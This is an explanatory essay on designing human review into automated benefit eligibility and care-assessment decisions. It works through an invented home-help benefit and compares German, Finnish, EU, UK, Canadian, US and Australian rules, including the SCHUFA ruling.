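# Where human review belongs in automated eligibility and assessment decisions

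## How an automated decision on eligibility or need is made

Governments and insurers decide who qualifies for a benefit, how much they receive and what level of care they need. Software often does part of this work, and sometimes all of it. Swedish agencies have made automated decisions since the 1970s, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020). The auditors surveyed 13 agencies, which made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. Software alone made 121 million of them, and none involved AI.

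Most of the software is rule-based, meaning that people write the rules and the program applies them. *Technology and Public Law*, a book chapter on automation in government, distinguishes these systems from machine learning, in which the system infers its rules from past data. At Services Australia, the agency that pays Australian social security benefits, around 95 percent of automated workflows are rules-based, as iTnews reported in *Services Australia refines public data to guide external AI use*. The agency says in its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* that it does not use AI to process claims.

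Agencies have good reasons to automate. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, point out that officials tire, forget and disagree with one another, and that a single algorithm can treat like cases more consistently. In 2022, nearly half of the refusals in SNAP, the American food assistance programme, either rested on an official's incorrect decision or lacked proper notice, according to Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*.

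Five minutes of an officer's time on each of those 121 million Swedish decisions would take about ten million hours, or a year's work for some 6,300 people at 1,600 hours each. No agency can have a person check every stage of every decision, so whoever designs such a system has to decide at which stage human review prevents the most harm.

### Eligibility, assessment and an invented benefit

Eligibility decisions determine whether a person qualifies, and assessment decisions determine how much she receives, at what level, or how urgently. In American unemployment insurance, as Martin and colleagues describe it, an official mainly checks whether the claimant earned enough beforehand and whether she lost her job through no fault of her own, which are both eligibility questions. The size of her weekly payment is an assessment question.

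Suppose a benefit called Home Help pays 200 a week to a person who lives at home and cannot reasonably manage there without assistance. The payment falls by 0.50 for each 1 she earns above 150 a week. Separately, an assessor completes a questionnaire about daily tasks. Fixed rules turn the answers into a needs score from 0 to 40, which sets her care level.

Take an applicant who earns 190. She is 40 over the threshold, half of 40 is 20, and her payment is 180:

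payment = 200 − 0.50 × (190 − 150) = 180

The payment reaches zero at earnings of 550. To the applicant this looks the same as a refusal, although she may still be eligible and would get money again if her hours fell. Real rules are similar. For a single person who is not the main carer of a child, Services Australia reduces JobSeeker, the Australian unemployment payment, by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income between $150 and $256, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that.

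The payment and the care level also differ in who decides them. An automated decision takes effect without a person considering the individual case. In decision support, software gives a score or recommendation to a person, who then decides. Home help uses both. The software sets and makes the payment of 180 by itself, while the assessor receives a suggested care level and confirms it or objects.

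Official usage is often broader. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) of the OPC, the office that drafts Australia's federal legislation, uses "automated decision making" to include systems that only recommend a decision, summarise a file or match data. The narrower sense is more useful for deciding where to place reviewers, because it depends on whether anybody looked at the case. Even so, the distinction can be unclear in practice. People tend to accept a computer's output even when other information shows it to be wrong, which researchers call automation bias, and an assessor who confirms every suggested level contributes little to the decision.

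Martin and colleagues place automated tools on a spectrum of autonomy. Software that turns scanned forms into readable text is near the low end. Programs that check draft decisions for errors, flag suspicious claims, or propose a result for an official to review are further along, and a system that decides the claim alone is at the far end. They argue that scrutiny should rise with a system's autonomy, since heavy safeguards on harmless tools make claimants wait longer. That seems right as a starting point, but autonomy is an imperfect guide to harm, as the handling of income data shows.

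### The stages of a decision

A decision on home help passes through seven stages: writing the business rules, collecting data, establishing facts, calculating or classifying, issuing the decision, reviewing it, and auditing the system. At each stage, a person can do something useful but cannot see everything.

Business rules restate a law or policy as instructions for the software. For home help, they contain the figures 200, 150 and 0.50, a definition of earnings, and the table that converts a needs score into a care level. *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australia's federal complaints body, recommends that each rule cite the section of the Act behind it and that the rules keep the Act's structure, so that people can compare the two. Correct rules can still be coded wrongly, so the guide also recommends that policy staff take part in test cases.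 A lawyer working at this stage can catch a wrong threshold before it affects anyone. But the lawyer cannot see the applicants, and so cannot tell whether people with irregular hours will be able to say what they earned in a given week.

The system's rules also have to be updated when the law changes. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2025) found that Australian agencies unlawfully cancelled 964 people's income support because the system was not updated after a 2022 amendment required someone to consider their circumstances first. Old versions of the rules must also remain available, since a backdated claim may fall under an earlier version of the law.

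Data come from the applicant, third parties and the agency's existing records. Services Australia, for example, says in *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use* that it pre-fills customer records automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that outdated or unchecked data can enter a decision this way without any officer examining them, and advises that the system prompt for new information where a fact is likely to change.

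Sweden's Social Insurance Agency makes about nine million decisions a year on the income figure used to calculate sickness and parental benefits. Many applicants confirm the earlier figure even when it is wrong, and the agency carries out only limited checks. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions* (2026) estimates that this leads to underpayment in around 40,000 cases a year. Asking an applicant to confirm an old figure would rank as a low-autonomy and fairly harmless use of automation, but it can determine how much money a family has to live on.

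An officer at the data stage can telephone the applicant, ask for a payslip, or notice that many people have trouble with the same question. Many Swedish applicants, for example, did not know what "annual working hours" meant. But the officer cannot tell from the screen whether an income figure is out of date or whether a change has gone unreported. Swedish agencies do too little to prompt people to report changes, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Ineffective processing of changed circumstances in the social insurance system* (2026), and reporting is harder for people without access to e-services and for some who are old, disabled or not fluent in the language.

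Next, someone has to turn the data into findings about the applicant. An employer's record of a month's wages does not show what she earned in a particular week. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that produced incorrect or inflated debts for over 600,000 people, went wrong at about this point. For the care level, an assessor has to talk to her, probably in her home, about whether she can get out of the bath alone and whether she can do it on a bad day. The assessor can weigh conflicting accounts and notice when an applicant is playing down her difficulties, but cannot see how a colleague in the next town would have scored her. Coglianese and Lai cite evidence that results in American disability claims vary markedly from one official to another.

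A person can quickly repeat the calculation by hand, but the same inputs and rule will give 180 again, whether or not 180 is right. A reviewer can notice more at the classification step, where the software compares the needs score with fixed cut-offs, as Australia's aged care tool does on a larger scale. A single point can separate two care levels. An assessor who has met the applicant may see that the level does not fit her, but cannot tell from one case whether the applicant is unusual or the cut-off is in the wrong place for everyone. A machine-learning system is harder to review because it has no rule written by a person to compare with the Act.

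The applicant is then notified of the decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considers a bare printout of the outcome insufficient. A statement of reasons should give the findings of fact, show that the decision-maker used the right legal test, and list the ways to challenge the result. The letter can omit the full calculation as long as the audit trail, the system's record of each step, contains it and the applicant can ask for it. Giving reasons is courteous and also helps catch errors. If a letter gives only the figure 180, the applicant has nothing to check. If it also gives weekly earnings of 190, the applicant can check that figure and is the person most likely to know whether it is correct. An officer can hold back a letter that looks wrong, but cannot see how the recipient will understand it.

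The OPC explains that Australian legislation typically treats an automated decision as the decision of a nominated person, often a minister or the head of the department. That person is responsible for the decision but may never have heard of the applicant, so a named official at this stage is not evidence that anyone considered the case.

If she objects, the agency can reconsider its own decision (internal review), or an independent tribunal can reconsider it and substitute another (merits review). The reviewer hears her explanation and may receive new evidence. But review covers only the decisions people object to. Someone who is 5 a week short may never notice, and someone who gets 5 too much has little reason to complain.

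An auditor looks at the system across many cases and can find patterns that no single file contains. A caseworker who opened one of the Swedish files would see an income figure that the applicant had confirmed. Martin and colleagues recommend keeping a "human alongside the loop", which means that the agency regularly has people check a random sample of the system's outputs for correctness and fairness. Complaints are another source of evidence. Audits usually come after payments have been made or missed, and an estimate of how many people lost money does not identify them. Agencies also tend to neglect audits. The three that the Swedish National Audit Office examined in 2020 worked systematically to ensure that their IT systems functioned, but monitored the correctness of fully automated decisions only to a limited extent.

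### Isolated mistakes and systematic errors

If an officer types 290 instead of 190 into the home-help file, the reduction becomes 70, the payment becomes 130, and one applicant loses 50 a week. This is an isolated mistake because its cause lies in that one case.

A systematic error is a fault in a rule, data source or assumption that makes every case of a certain kind wrong. Suppose parliament has raised the earnings threshold from 140 to 150 and nobody has updated the software. Our applicant now receives 175 instead of 180. This loss is much smaller than the one the typing mistake caused, but everyone who earns between 150 and 540 also receives 5 too little. If there are 20,000 of them, they lose 100,000 a week in total. Each file looks correct on its own. The OPC lists "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" among the risks of automation.

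These faults call for different checks. To find the typing mistake, someone has to compare that particular file with a payslip. Studying the business rules will not reveal it, and checking a random sample of files will show how common such mistakes are but correct only those in the sample. A reviewer will find the wrong threshold by working out a single file from the Act, but one who relies on the software's figure of 140 will approve a thousand files without noticing the fault. This check has to start from something outside the system, such as the text of the law or a test case whose correct answer someone has worked out independently.

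Sampling helps find a systematic error that nobody suspects, but it helps less if the affected cases are rare. If each of the 40,000 Swedish underpayments counts as one of the nine million decisions, about one decision in 225 is affected. A random sample of 100 decisions would then have a 64 percent chance of containing no affected decision (0.9956 to the power of 100).

A single correction can fix a systematic error in every case it affects. Coglianese and Lai observe that correcting a shared algorithm may be easier than retraining a large number of officials. For home help, the correction is to change 140 to 150. This fixes future payments, but to correct past ones the agency has to work out whom it underpaid and by how much, which it can do only if its records show the earnings and the threshold used for each payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman therefore wants agencies to plan for large-scale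 errors before a system starts, with options that range from suspending decisions to remaking them one by one or waiving debts for everyone affected.

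## Separating the arithmetic from the judgement

An applicant who gets 180 a week receives one letter and sees a single decision. The system's designer has to break that decision into a dozen or so smaller questions, because they call for three kinds of work. In an arithmetic step, the answer follows from the written rule once the facts are settled. In a fact-finding step, someone establishes what is true of the applicant, such as her income in a given fortnight. In a judgement step, a person weighs circumstances or applies an open standard such as "reasonable".

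Arithmetic here means not only doing sums but also comparing a date with a deadline or looking up a care level in a table.

### A test for each step

The designer first writes the decision as a list of questions with one answer each, in the order the agency needs the answers. A question is a fact-finding step if it is about the applicant and evidence could show the answer to be wrong. For every other question, the designer imagines two competent officials with the same settled facts and written rule. The step is arithmetic if they would have to reach the same answer, and judgement if they could properly differ.

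A step is arithmetic if the rule allows only one answer, whether or not officials agree in practice. Two officials who trained together may agree on nearly every case out of habit, but their step is still a judgement if the rule doesn't require them to agree. If two others get different answers to 200 − 20 because one of them slipped, the step is still arithmetic, because only one answer is correct under the rule. German social law has a separate provision for such slips. Under section 38 of Social Code Book X, which the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *SGB X* reproduces, an authority may correct writing errors, calculation errors and similar obvious mistakes in a decision at any time.

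For home help, the test gives these results:

| Question | Would two officials have to agree? | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Where does she sleep, and how often? | Facts not yet settled | Fact-finding |
| 2. Does that count as living at home? | Yes if she is there every night; otherwise no, because the rule does not define "at home" | Arithmetic or judgement |
| 3. Which daily tasks can she do alone? | Facts not yet settled | Fact-finding |
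| 4. Can she reasonably manage without assistance? | No | Judgement |
| 5. What did her employer pay her, and for which work? | Facts not yet settled | Fact-finding |
| 6. Which of those payments are earnings? | Yes for payments that the definition covers clearly; no for the rest | Arithmetic or judgement |
| 7. How far are earnings of 190 above 150? | Yes: 40 | Arithmetic |
| 8. What is the reduction? | Yes: 20 | Arithmetic |
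| 9. What is the payment? | Yes: 180 | Arithmetic |
| 10. What rating does she get on each item of the questionnaire? | No | Judgement |
| 11. What is the total score? | Yes | Arithmetic |
| 12. Which care level goes with that score? | Yes | Arithmetic |
| 13. Does the suggested level suit her? | No | Judgement |

Only five of the thirteen steps are arithmetic in every case. The software can calculate the 180 without help, but the figure depends on the answers to the first six questions, and a mistake in any of them carries through to the payment.

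Questions 2 and 6 require judgement for some applicants but not for others. If an applicant spends three nights a week at her daughter's flat, more evidence won't settle whether she lives "at home", since everybody already agrees where she sleeps. The designer can let the software decide the plain cases and send the others to an official, but only if the form collects enough information to tell them apart. If it has just one box, "I live at home", the applicant will make the judgement herself, probably without realising it.

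Fact-finding also needs care, because software can appear to do it. Ludwigs and Velling (2023), in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, explain that under partial automation officials usually establish the facts and a machine then applies the rule to them. Under full automation, the software also collects, evaluates and verifies the data. In practice, an agency often manages this by accepting what it has been told. Official guidance to German tax offices, quoted by Heintzen (2020) in *Moderne Gesichter des Grundsatzes behördlicher Amtsermittlung des Sachverhalts*, allows them to assume that a tax return is complete and correct unless something tangible suggests otherwise. This replaces the question of what a taxpayer earned with the question of what figure is in the return, which software can answer.

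Heintzen thinks this is defensible for tax, because the authorities cannot examine every return closely and can usually pay back money taken by mistake. He contrasts tax with asylum, where Germany's Constitutional Court has held that the duty to clarify the facts can extend to the limit of what is reasonable. By the same reasoning, an agency has a better case for accepting an applicant's own earnings figure than for accepting her account of whether she can get out of the bath. An underpayment leaves her with too little to live on for a time, but the agency can make it up later, which it cannot do for help she missed.

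### The questionnaire as a mixed case

Questions 10 to 12, the questionnaire and the fixed rules behind it, make up a scoring instrument. The process ends in a calculation, but the assessor also uses her judgement during the home visit, so people see the process differently depending on which part they look at.

Suppose the home-help questionnaire has ten items, such as bathing, dressing and preparing a meal. The assessor rates each from 0 (manages alone) to 4 (needs help throughout). A total from 10 to 19 gives care level 2, with five hours of help a week, and a total from 20 to 29 gives level 3, with nine hours.

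Two assessors visit the same applicant. She washes herself, but on some days she needs a hand to steady her as she climbs out of the bath. Both assessors write this down. The first considers it a 2, which the form describes as "needs someone nearby". The second considers it a 3, "needs physical help with part of the task". They agree on the other nine items:

first assessor: 2 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 19, so level 2

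second assessor: 3 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 20, so level 3

The one point is worth four hours of help a week. Both assessors have the facts right and have added correctly, so anybody who checks the arithmetic will approve both results. If the other nine items had come to 12 instead of 17, the totals would have been 14 and 15, and the disagreement would have made no difference.

Assessors do not have to disagree often for this to matter. Suppose a second assessor, rating each item independently, gives the same rating as the first on 80 percent of items, a point more on 10 percent and a point less on 10 percent. An applicant who scored 19 with the first assessor then has about a 35 percent chance of scoring 20 or more with the second. For an applicant who scored 15, the chance is about one in a thousand. These rates are invented, and assuming independence is probably too optimistic,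 since an assessor who is strict about bathing is likely to be strict about meals too. Even when the ratings are added correctly, the total measures an applicant's needs only as accurately as the ratings do.

The scoring rules also contain judgements that neither assessor can see during the home visit. Somebody chose these ten items, weighted them equally and put the boundary at 20. If bathing counted double, the totals would be 21 and 23, and the applicant would get nine hours from either assessor.

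Support at Home, Australia's home-care programme for older people, uses the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*, an assessor interviews the person at home and enters information about mobility, cognition, daily living and wider circumstances. The software converts the entries into scores and sorts the person into one of eight funding classes. Australia's health department describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm and denies that it is AI. That is a fair description of the scoring and sorting, but the result also depends on the assessor's judgement in making the entries and the designers' judgement in writing the scoring rules, which the government had not released when the article appeared.

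Anyone who reviews a scored decision should therefore spend most of their time on the ratings. They can check a rating only if the assessor recorded the observation behind it, for example "steadied by her son on two of the last seven days". If the file contains only the numbers, a reviewer can do little more than add them up again.

### Where legislation draws the line

Germany wrote a version of this division into three codes, effective 1 January 2017. Their wording differs in ways that affect what an agency may automate.

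Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general code, is the most restrictive. As reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, it allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and there is "neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation" (*weder ein Ermessen noch ein Beurteilungsspielraum*). Discretion here means a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, as when a law provides that an authority "may" waive a debt. A margin of appreciation is leeway in deciding whether an open condition is met at all, and the courts review it only to a limited extent. The Finance Committee of the German parliament proposed the section. According to Ludwigs and Velling, the committee's reason, given in the legislative record, was that exercising discretion and assessing the facts of an individual case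 both require a human act of will.

The other two provisions do not mention discretion. Section 31a of Social Code Book X, in the Bundesagentur für Arbeit text, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision if there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code has almost the same condition. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, explain that it covers a narrower field, letting tax offices make, correct, withdraw or amend tax assessments automatically from the information they hold and what the taxpayer has told them. Both provisions authorise the agency directly, without a further law. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, points out that under these two codes the administration decides at its own discretion whether to automate fully. Section 35a reserves that choice to lawmakers, which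 also fits the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

A German home-help agency would probably come under the social code, which seems to allow far more automation than section 35a, though the difference is smaller where decisions involve discretion. According to the Finance Committee's explanation of section 31a, quoted by Ludwigs and Velling, an official must be involved where there is discretion or a margin of appreciation, or where software cannot apply the legal condition to the facts.

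This last requirement concerns open legal terms, on which the codes do differ. German law contains many vague terms that leave the authority no leeway, because the courts decide for themselves what the terms mean in each case. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of "prevailing public interest". In legal theory such a term has one correct answer, even though two competent officials could disagree about it, so there is no margin of appreciation and the wording of section 35a is satisfied. Some German scholars want to read section 35a as excluding these terms too. Ludwigs and Velling reply that neither the wording nor the drafting history supports that reading. They argue that the looser phrase in the social and tax codes covers the problem better, since a difficult open term is itself a reason for an official to take the case.

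The two-officials test is therefore stricter than the letter of section 35a. Under the test, "cannot reasonably manage" is always a judgement step, while under section 35a that depends on how closely a court would review it. The test is the better guide for a designer, who needs to know whether software can produce the answer.

All three codes also provide for facts that the system did not ask about. Under the second sentence of section 31a, an authority that uses automatic means must take account of relevant facts that the applicant reports and the automatic procedure would not pick up. The general code has a matching rule in section 24, which Ludwigs and Velling expect to prevent full automation in most complex cases. Tax returns have a field where taxpayers can state why an official should look at the return, and tax offices also select some returns at random. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer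 note that the other two codes do not specify how a person makes such a request. A benefits agency therefore has to design that process itself, and if its online form has no free-text box, an applicant has no obvious way to use this right.

So far agencies have used section 35a only for simple matters. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name vehicle registration and notices for the broadcasting fee, which German households pay to fund public broadcasters. The treaty provision on those notices, in Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, repeats the ban on discretion in the same terms. According to Heintzen, automation went furthest in tax because the principles of legality and equal taxation leave little room for discretion in substantive tax law, whereas general administrative law has many provisions that let officials choose or require them to weigh interests.

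Ludwigs and Velling describe the ban on automating discretionary decisions as a warning to lawmakers, who can set it aside in a specific statute within the limits of the constitution. Bavaria left the ban out of its Digital Act of 2022. Bavarian authorities must instead check their automated systems regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and must offer people advice and hearings by non-digital means. Where section 35a does apply, however, an automated decision that required discretion is unlawful in both form and substance and may be void, according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer.

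Finland's rules follow the individual steps more closely. Parliament approved them on 23 February 2023 and they took effect on 1 May that year, with an 18-month transition for systems already in use, according to the pension insurer Varma's *Automated decision-making*. Job Market Finland's *Instructions and support* summarises section 53e of the Finnish Administrative Procedure Act, which defines a decision as automated if no natural person reviews and approves the decision that concludes the matter. An authority may decide a matter automatically only if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. Otherwise, a human takes over the matter, according to the Finnish Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making*.

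The second situation is a useful addition because it means a decision can be automated under this definition even when a person has judged part of it. In a Finnish home-help agency, an official could decide whether the applicant can reasonably manage alone, and the software would then work out the 180 and send the letter. If the official also had to approve the letter, the decision would no longer be automated. PRH, Finland's patent and registration office, makes the same distinction. Its system sometimes only drafts a decision, which an officer then verifies and finalises.

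The questionnaire is harder to classify. An assessor rates the applicant individually on bathing, meals and eight other things, and software could then convert the ratings into level 2 and issue the result. But nobody would have considered whether five hours a week is enough for her. Someone must consider this if the law entitles her to the help she reasonably needs, but not if it entitles her to the level set for her score. A designer should establish which entitlement applies before treating the ratings as sufficient human consideration.

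Australia's Administrative Review Council, then the government's advisory body on administrative law, drew a similar line in a 2004 report, *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making*. The council concluded that systems that make decisions themselves are generally suitable only where no discretion is involved, and that agencies should not automate discretion. It accepted software that helps officials exercise discretion, provided the software does not steer them towards a particular outcome. This condition is hard to meet, because any recommended result, such as the suggested care level in home help, steers the official by design. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn of automation bias in German practice too, where the law places few limits on decision support.

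### Writing the rule is also a judgement

Critics can rightly object that the arithmetic steps look free of judgement only because somebody exercised that judgement earlier. The home-help rule shows how much money can depend on it.

The rule counts earnings above 150 "a week". Suppose an applicant gets 380 for a fortnight in which she earned 300 in the first week and 80 in the second. The software could divide the wage evenly, giving 190 in each week, or it could assign the earnings to the week in which she worked:

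averaged: 180 + 180 = 360

by week worked: 125 + 200 = 325

The difference is 35 a fortnight. Averaging favours the applicant here because it lets her use the part of the second week's threshold that would otherwise go unused. It could work against her under another benefit rule. Two competent officials who had only the phrase "a week" could choose different methods, so the step counts as a judgement under the test. It becomes arithmetic once the agency writes down which method applies. The test therefore classifies steps by how complete the written rule currently is, and the table above would need revising whenever the rule changed.

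Somebody will always fill such a gap, because a program cannot run with the question left open. If the policy staff have not noticed it, a programmer will choose whichever method is easier to code, and will probably not think of it as a decision about anyone's money. The agency can remedy this by listing the choices it made in turning the law into instructions and having a person with authority over the policy approve each one. In some agencies the power to make these choices is explicit. The Finnish Immigration Service's *Automated decision* tells applicants that the service itself writes the rules its system uses to check whether an application meets the legal requirements. These include applications for first residence permits for studies and for Finnish citizenship.

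### Cases the rule did not foresee

The other objection concerns the individual applicant. Open Forum's article cites the American researcher Michael Lipsky, who argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that front-line officials need discretion because rules are always incomplete, resources are limited and every client is different. If officials lose that discretion, an assessment can take account only of what the tool allows for.

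Suppose our applicant earns 190 a week but has to pay a neighbour 60 to sit with her disabled son while she works. The home-help rule does not mention such costs. Two officials with these facts would both have to calculate 180, so the step passes the test, but the answer may still defeat the purpose of the benefit. The test identifies steps where the rule allows only one answer, but it cannot show that the answer is good.

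What a person can do about it depends on the rest of the law. If no provision lets the agency depart from the formula, an official has no more power than the software and can only report the problem to whoever can change the rule. But another section of the Act might provide that the agency should normally apply the formula and may disregard some earnings in exceptional circumstances. Every calculation then requires a judgement, because somebody has to ask whether the applicant is exceptional before the 180 can stand. A designer who reads only the section containing the formula will miss the need for that judgement. German lawyers call this intended discretion, where the law indicates the normal result but the official must check for an unusual case. Ludwigs and Velling agree with scholars who hold that, because of this check, section 35a does not permit full automation of such decisions.

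### Exercising discretion once, in advance

Defenders of automation answer both objections by arguing that an agency can exercise its discretion once, publicly, when it makes the rule, rather than privately in thousands of individual cases. For example, it could decide that the cost of care for a disabled child should be deducted from earnings, publish that rule, and apply it to everyone. This would keep the consistency that makes automation attractive, and people who thought the rule unfair could challenge it before it affected them.

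German law partly accepts this. Authorities there issue internal instructions that commit them to using their discretion in a certain way, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call this a borderline case of permissible automation. Ludwigs and Velling go further, arguing that software may make a decision when only one result remains lawful, because the decision is then in substance no longer discretionary. But they limit this to cases where the choice has been removed for general reasons, such as an internal instruction. An algorithm cannot yet recognise when one applicant's particular circumstances have removed the choice.

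Coglianese and Lai make a related argument about machine learning. American legislation often gives agencies goals as vague as "public interest, convenience, and necessity", whereas the designers of a learning system have to state its goal with mathematical precision. They suggest this may make administration more accountable. The same applies to written rules, but their precision helps the public only if the public can see them. When an agency uses scoring rules to set an older Australian's care level, it has exercised its discretion in advance, but she cannot dispute the scoring while the government keeps those rules secret.

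Replacing discretion with a fixed rule has drawbacks even when the rule is published. The agency can respond only to circumstances the rule's writers anticipated, so the childcare rule helps the mother who pays her neighbour but not a woman who pays a neighbour to sit with her elderly father. The applicant also loses the chance to persuade anyone. Under section 35 of Social Code Book X, the reasons for a discretionary decision must show which considerations the authority relied on. Under a fixed rule, these considerations are the same for everybody, and nothing she says about her own life can alter them. Mistakes also take longer to correct. An official can treat the next unusual case differently the same afternoon, but changing an automated rule requires changing the software, which Ludwigs and Velling warn can take considerable time when the program is complex.

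The reply is strongest for unusual circumstances that recur often enough for an agency to describe them in advance, such as childcare costs, and weak for those that are rare or hard to put into words. For home help, it is sensible to write rules for the recurring circumstances and keep a question on the form for the others, such as "Is there anything about your situation that these questions have missed?", with an official who reads the answers and has the power to act on them.

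## Finding out where the law requires a person

Laws on automated decisions differ most in when a person has to act. Some require an official to consider the case before the decision takes effect. Others give the applicant a right to have a person review the decision afterwards, and some only require someone to supervise the system. For each decision the home-help applicant receives, the designer has to find out whether a rule covers it, which kind of rule it is, and what the reviewer or supervisor must be able to do.

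These requirements are easy to confuse because the same officer may meet several of them. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation, separates two legal roles of human review in the UK. Review can determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated", and it can be a duty the agency has to carry out. An officer's review may take a decision outside the special rules on automation if it happens before the letter goes out, but not if it follows a complaint, because the software has already made the decision by then.

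### Before the decision, after it, or over the system

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, notes that Europe's data protection authorities read this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects, although the wording suggests that someone has to invoke the right. An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

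Regulators enforce the prohibition. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation. Uber has appealed. It calls the fine disproportionate and says people are now involved in these decisions, according to *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026).

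A benefits agency will usually need the exception for decisions authorised by law. Consent is a doubtful basis when an applicant might lose her benefit by refusing, and the contract exception is more useful to a private insurer. Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22 entitles an applicant to human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. Under the legal exception, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, so her right to ask for a person depends largely on national legislation, such as the German and Finnish provisions that limit the automation of discretion.

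The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights group EDRi thought the proposal would weaken the article, and its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that the change appeared to be missing from a draft by the member states. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* goes through the GDPR changes in that position without mentioning Article 22, which suggests, but does not prove, that the member states left the article alone. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament also has a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise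 privacy concerns*. The current Article 22 applies until the EU adopts a change.

The UK has already replaced its version with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which since 5 February 2026 have allowed organisations to fully automate most significant decisions if they have safeguards in place. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describing this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Article 22C, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, requires the organisation to inform the person about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For most decisions, UK law therefore requires human intervention only when the person affected asks for it.

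Article 22B still prohibits software from taking a decision alone if the decision rests even partly on special category data, such as health data. One exception applies when the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind the decision. The only other exception applies when there is a ground of substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

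These conditions apply to home help because whether an applicant can get out of the bath is information about her health. An agency that wants software to set her care level therefore needs to meet one of them. The payment of 180 depends on her earnings, but also on whether she can reasonably manage at home, so if the software decides eligibility and payment together, the decision is based partly on health data. A designer who has heard that the UK relaxed its rules could easily overlook these conditions.

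Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a Treasury Board policy that binds federal departments, bases the requirement for a human decision on the estimated harm a system could do. It has four impact levels, ranging from level I for decisions with brief and reversible effects to level IV for decisions with permanent ones. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

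A department finds the level by completing a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which turns its answers into a percentage. Level III starts just above 50 percent. If the department can show enough measures to reduce the risks, the assessment takes 15 percent off the score. A system that starts at 55 percent then falls to level II, and the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. The assessment has the same weakness near a cut-off as the instrument that scores applicants.

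US federal law requires states to certify households for food assistance (SNAP) using staff employed under a merit system, meaning public employees hired and promoted for their ability. States can use software to calculate the benefit amount, but one of these employees must determine eligibility.

Two other sets of rules mainly require supervision of the system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, but it does not require anyone to approve each result. M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued to US federal agencies in April 2025, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Agencies must also offer people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal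 where appropriate.

Supervising an AI system does not satisfy a separate legal duty to consider each case individually. An agency in the EU could supervise its system well under Article 14 of the AI Act and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR if no law authorised the software to decide and nobody looked at the applicant's file.

### What the person must be able to do

Under the authorities' guidelines on Article 22, which Rijo quotes, an organisation cannot avoid the article merely by having an employee sign every decision, because human involvement must be more than "a token review". The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a less obvious version of the problem in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023.

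SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells this score to banks. After a bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general description. It argued that it had not decided anything, because the bank chose whether to lend.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so in practice the score determined the outcome, whoever signed the letter. The Court was also concerned that applicants would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain its method to the applicant, and the bank could not explain it because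 it did not know the method.

The same reasoning could apply to home help. Suppose a contractor's software suggests care levels, and the agency's assessors change 3 of every 1,000. The suggestions might be good, so that rate does not prove that the assessors defer to the software, but the agency would need other evidence that they really decide, such as notes explaining why they accepted a level in difficult cases. If they accept nearly everything without looking, the contractor's suggested level is probably the real decision. The Court did not set a percentage at which a recipient draws "strongly" on a score, so agencies in borderline cases cannot be certain whether they do.

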